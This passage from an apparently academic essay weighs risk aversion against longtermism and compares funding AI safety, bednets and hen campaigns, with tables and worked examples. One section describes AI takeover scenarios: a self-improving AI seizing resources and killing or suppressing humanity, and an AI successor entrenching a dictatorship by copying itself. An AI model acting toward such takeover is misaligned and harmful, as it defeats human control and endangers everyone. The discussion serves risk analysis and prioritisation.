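Future people raise a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be risk-averse. Or you can wait until your stable thirties and have a different child, who would be sure of a satisfactory life and would grow up to enjoy risk. Either choice is wrong by the standards of the child you have, because the first child's caution supports waiting and the second child's taste for risk supports having the first child instead.

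Pettigrew's partial answer is that if every population we might affect would reject a risk, we should reject it too, even if we don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles return if populations are risk-averse to different degrees. The second point seems less damaging in this case, because if every possible population had a k well above 1.4, they would all rank Pettigrew's two charities the same way.

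Mogensen argues that Pettigrew combines attitudes in the wrong order. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a risk function to the totals. We could instead apply each person's risk function to that person's own prospects and then add up the results. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to Mogensen, gives an example in which the order changes the choice. Asa and Bea can each have 2 units of welfare for certain, or they can take a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. If the odds are even and both have the risk function r(x) = x², the gamble is worth 1.25 to each, so both prefer the sure thing. But the gamble is certain to produce a total of 5, while the sure thing produces 4, so the gamble is better on Pettigrew's method whatever attitude to risk we use.

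Buchak thinks we should defer to people's attitudes to risk because we shouldn't subject them to risks they might reject for themselves. Mogensen thinks anyone convinced by this should follow people's preferences about their own lives when they all agree. Pettigrew replies that we have to justify our attitude to risk to the people affected, but not the choice itself. Utilitarianism requires us to value total welfare but leaves open how cautiously to pursue it, so we can use the attitudes of the people affected to decide that. Asa and Bea disagree with the result only because each is considering her own welfare and not the total.

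Mogensen answers that a strict utilitarian has no reason to fill the gap in this way. If only good outcomes matter, the attitudes of the people affected count for no more than any other reasonable attitudes. Giving them priority would require a separate ideal of respect for persons, and Pettigrew's argument is aimed at people who don't rely on one. Mogensen seems right about this, but the objection affects only the extension to risk-neutral donors, and the original argument still applies to a utilitarian who is already risk-averse.

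Reversing the order doesn't help Pettigrew either, because extinction affects whether future people exist. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where they never exist, so we can't calculate what a gamble on survival is worth to them. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the far future. We could treat non-existence as a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do, but Mogensen finds this incredible.

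Another method is to work out people's prospects assuming that their population exists, and then apply Buchak's rule again across the possible populations. Mogensen gives a counterexample that he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Two options are identical except that, in one of three equally likely outcomes, the second option adds a person with a life worth living. Adding this person lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56. The extra person makes the populations in two of the outcomes the same, so the method now penalises risk within that population as well as between populations.

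### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even if we should be very risk-averse, it doesn't follow that we should hasten extinction. We could work directly on the threats that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, a given reduction in the chance of a long miserable future is better if it makes a happy or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Working on these threats could also help people alive now.

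Pettigrew's own numbers suggest that this work wouldn't have to achieve much. At k = 1.5, a donation would rank equally with one to the Quiet End Foundation if it cut the probability of a long miserable future by about 0.0006% of its current level and made the middling future more likely instead. The Quiet End Foundation cuts that probability by about 0.001%, but it also makes the better futures less likely. Pettigrew's test with improved futures doesn't resolve this objection, because he gave the same improvement to both charities and never compared improving the future with ending it.

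Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that threats of this kind are hard to eliminate and could return. They also concede that Buchak's rule weakens one common argument for survival, that it would give humanity time to learn more about its prospects and gain useful abilities. A new ability can add a middling outcome to the ranking, which sometimes takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

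Their reply removes the case for hastening extinction but doesn't restore the case for preventing it. In Pettigrew's model, a person with k = 1.5 should still prefer doing nothing to supporting the Happy Future Fund. Strong longtermism could still be true for that person, since making a long miserable future less likely also improves the far future. The cut of 0.0006% would be worth about 9 million years of very happy life to them, compared with about 7,000 years from saving a hundred children.

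## What risk aversion implies for work on AI risk

Work on AI risk could make a long, miserable future less likely. AI matters to Greaves and MacAskill's argument partly because an AI catastrophe need not end in extinction. They describe two ways it could leave a large population living under a bad regime for as long as civilisation lasts.

One is a takeover, in which an AI system about as capable as a human designs better and better versions of itself, gathers resources for whatever aims it has, and either kills humanity or permanently suppresses it. The other is what they call entrenchment, in which an authoritarian country builds superintelligence before anyone else and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army make rebellion impossible, and before the leader dies he hands power to an AI system that shares his goals. That system could rule indefinitely because it can copy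 itself and doesn't age.

Either kind of ruler might want a large population. Almost any ambitious project, from building temples to doing research, goes better with more workers and resources, which is a reason to settle other star systems. Many of the workers might be AIs, but Greaves and MacAskill think AIs could have moral status. A dictator might also want human followers.

If the population will be large whatever we do, work on AI risk improves lives that will exist anyway. That is good even if humanity's survival is bad in expectation. It is also good on most views that see nothing wrong with failing to create happy people. The exceptions are views on which we can't compare outcomes that contain different people, which Greaves and MacAskill reject as implausible.

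Preventing a permanent tyranny, unlike preventing extinction, doesn't make a long miserable future more likely. If the tyranny would be miserable, a risk-averse person has extra reason to prevent it. This answers part of Pettigrew's challenge in advance.

It is less clear how much AI work is like this. Greaves and MacAskill don't divide their estimate of the risk between extinction, misery and futures that are merely disappointing. If an AI system killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, that would count as extinction in Pettigrew's argument. Life under a permanent dictatorship might be tolerable for most people. Technical safety research that makes AI systems do what their owners intend should make an AI takeover less likely, but a dictator who wants an obedient successor needs the same research. Greaves and MacAskill's example also includes policy work to encourage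 cooperation between countries and companies, which seems better suited to preventing entrenchment.

### Three kinds of AI work

How a risk-averse person should rank AI projects depends on which futures they make more or less likely. Stopping a hostile AI system from killing everyone moves probability from extinction to survival. Preventing a cruel dictatorship, or the mistreatment of artificial minds, moves probability from a miserable future to a better one. Work on the values and institutions of a society that would survive anyway might move it from a mediocre future to a very good one.

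Pettigrew's four futures can be used to compare the three, although the calculations below are not his. In his model, raising the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 lowers the probability of a long miserable future by about one in a trillion. The table compares this with shifting the same one in a trillion of probability directly. Values are in years of very happy life.

| Change in probability | Expected value | Risk-averse about the world, k = 1.5 | Risk-averse about one's difference, k = 1.5 |
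|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction becomes less likely by 1 in 100,000 | +1,001 million | −8.9 million | −15.1 million |
| Extinction becomes more likely by 1 in 100,000 | −1,001 million | +8.9 million | −1,515 million |
| 1 in a trillion moves from long miserable to middling | +10 million | +15 million | +10 |
| 1 in a trillion moves from middling to long happy | +10 million | +48,000 | +10 |

For someone who is risk-averse about the world, hastening extinction gains about 9 million years. Directly reducing the chance of a miserable future by the same small amount gains about 15 million, because it doesn't make the better futures less likely.

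The last two rows have the same expected value, but under Buchak's rule reducing misery is about 300 times as valuable as pursuing the long happy future. The difference is this large because the happy future is very unlikely in Pettigrew's model. If it had a 1 in 10 chance, reducing misery would be only about three times as valuable. Concave utility also favours reducing misery, whatever the probability of the happy future.

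Equal shifts in probability may not be equally hard to achieve. Suppose one project makes the long happy future 1% more likely in relative terms, and another makes the long miserable future 1% less likely in relative terms. The happy future is initially 100 times as likely, so the first project shifts the probability by 100 times as much and has 100 times the expected value. At k = 1.5, the second project is still about three times as good as the first. The two are equally good at k = 1.4, which is also roughly where preventing extinction starts to look harmful.

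Someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make should not try to change the probability of extinction. If they lower it, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that they bring about a long miserable future, and if they raise it, there is a one-in-ten-billion chance that they destroy a long happy one. Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction therefore doesn't work for this person. The other two kinds of work have little appeal for them either, since each is worth about 10 years of happy life, even assuming it can't backfire, compared with about 7,000 for saving a hundred children.

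Pettigrew notes that counting artificial minds makes the best futures better and the worst futures worse but hardly changes the value of extinction, since few such minds would exist if humanity died out within a century. This widens the gap between his two charities and, by about the same proportion, increases the benefit of reducing misery directly.

Artificial minds could change the probabilities too. Pettigrew worries that people will give too little weight to the suffering of AIs, as they now do with farmed animals. If this made a long miserable future ten times as likely as he assumes, preventing extinction would look harmful once k rose above about 1.2, instead of 1.4. Someone with a k of 1.2 is only slightly risk-averse, and would give up an even chance of saving 100 lives to save 43 or 44 for certain.

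### The size of the risk and the money already spent

Newer surveys of experts give no reason to lower Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1% for the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues polled more than 2,500 AI researchers. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%.

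Greaves and MacAskill's account of spending is more out of date. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, and it spent less than $30 million a year on the problem. The field has grown a great deal since, so another $1 billion would probably achieve less now than it would have then.

The table shows how much these changes could matter. It compares spending $1 billion on AI safety with spending it on bednets, using the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. The last column applies to someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make themselves, with the equivalent number of certain lives in brackets as before.

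| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Share of that risk removed by $1 billion | AI safety's lead in expected value | k above which bednets win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4,000 times | 1.7 (30 lives) |
| 5% | 1% | 200,000 times | 2.6 (16 lives) |
| 5% | 0.1% | 20,000 times | 2.0 (25 lives) |
| 5% | 0.001% | 200 times | 1.4 (39 lives) |

The top row uses the 2021 assumptions. If the risk is 5%, AI safety still has a higher expected value than bednets even when the money is a thousand times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assumed. They say bednets would have the higher expected value if, for example, the risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for bednets. They think it would be unreasonable to believe both of those percentages, though they accept that the issue is contentious.

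The ranking of AI risk work against bednets depends much more on the assumed numbers for someone who is risk averse about the difference they make. If the risk is 5%, only a very risk-averse person would choose bednets, but if the money is also a thousand times less effective, mild risk aversion is enough.

Neither figure settles the matter for someone who is risk-averse about the world, because Pettigrew's reversal depends mainly on the chances of the two long futures. We can't get those chances from a single estimate of existential risk from AI, since it can combine extinction with survival under a terrible regime. Separate estimates of these two outcomes would be more useful than a more precise total.

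### Risk aversion in studies of AI policy

Economists usually apply risk aversion to each person's own consumption. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high if humanity survived, but the chance of extinction over those years would be about one in three.

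If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, instead of 1 as with log utility, society should stop much sooner, after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Higher consumption can then raise utility only up to a limit. In a more detailed version of the model, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be around 30%, because that limit doesn't apply to the value of extra years of life.

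Caution about consumption therefore favours limiting the risk from AI, as Greaves and MacAskill would expect. But Jones gives death a utility of zero, and everyone who survives in his examples has a life worth living, so Pettigrew's problem, which requires a future worse than extinction, can't arise in them.

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing AI risk, giving no weight to future generations. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 years of average consumption. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

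Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of them. His result depends more on the size of the risk than the longtermist one does. With his other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.5% still justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, but a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending. So Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, which is enough for their argument about future lives, would be too low for his argument about people alive today.

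Jones's spending figures are high because people value their own survival so much, not because of risk aversion. He fixes the value of a life separately, so a more sharply curved utility function would reduce the best level of spending, because each further cut in consumption would hurt more.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies risk aversion to the length and quality of each existing person's life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if all goes well. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. Bostrom then gives extra years less weight as a life gets longer, using a mild curvature of 0.26 from health economics. In the same now-or-never choice, this would lower the acceptable risk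 only to about 93%.

When Bostrom allows for delay, this kind of caution makes it best to wait somewhat longer for safety research. The best delay depends on the starting risk and the pace of safety work, but in many of his cases it is no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. He often favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, so his results don't count against strong longtermism, but they show that a risk-averse person who cares only about people alive today could accept a level of AI risk that a longtermist would consider far too high.

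In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson considers a planner who is risk-averse about total wellbeing in a population of fixed size. He argues that taking a long view should make this planner more willing to take risks. Suppose a policy has an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. With r(x) = x², it is worth −0.25 by itself, so the planner rejects it. But three independent policies like this are worth about 0.09 together, because a gain on one will probably offset a loss on another. A single policy can also become acceptable when the planner considers it alongside all the other risks society faces.

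Stefánsson's point about combining policies doesn't justify gambling on dangerous AI. It doesn't hold if the policies are too likely to fail together, and he excludes combinations that risk catastrophe or extinction. A society can recover from a failed tax reform and try something else, but later successes couldn't make up for an AI takeover.

Of these studies, Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities is the closest to the choice a donor faces, although it covers existential risk in general, not AI in particular, along with animal welfare. If the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last for 10,000 to 100,000 years, the report estimates that existential-risk projects are between 5 and 100 times as cost-effective as the next-best option, both in expected value and under Buchak's rule applied to the world. If the benefits last for only 100 to 1,000 years, these projects are about as cost-effective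 as campaigns to free hens from cages.

Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, the hen campaigns also did more than ten times as much good as malaria nets at almost every level of caution. A cautious donor who accepts those estimates and decides against funding work on AI risk should therefore probably choose the hen campaigns over malaria nets.

However, Duffy's results under Buchak's rule don't test Pettigrew's argument. The eight bad states in her model combine suffering among hens, suffering among shrimp and the loss of the future's value in a catastrophe. None includes a future in which humanity survives for a very long time in misery, so preventing a catastrophe can't make the worst outcome more likely.
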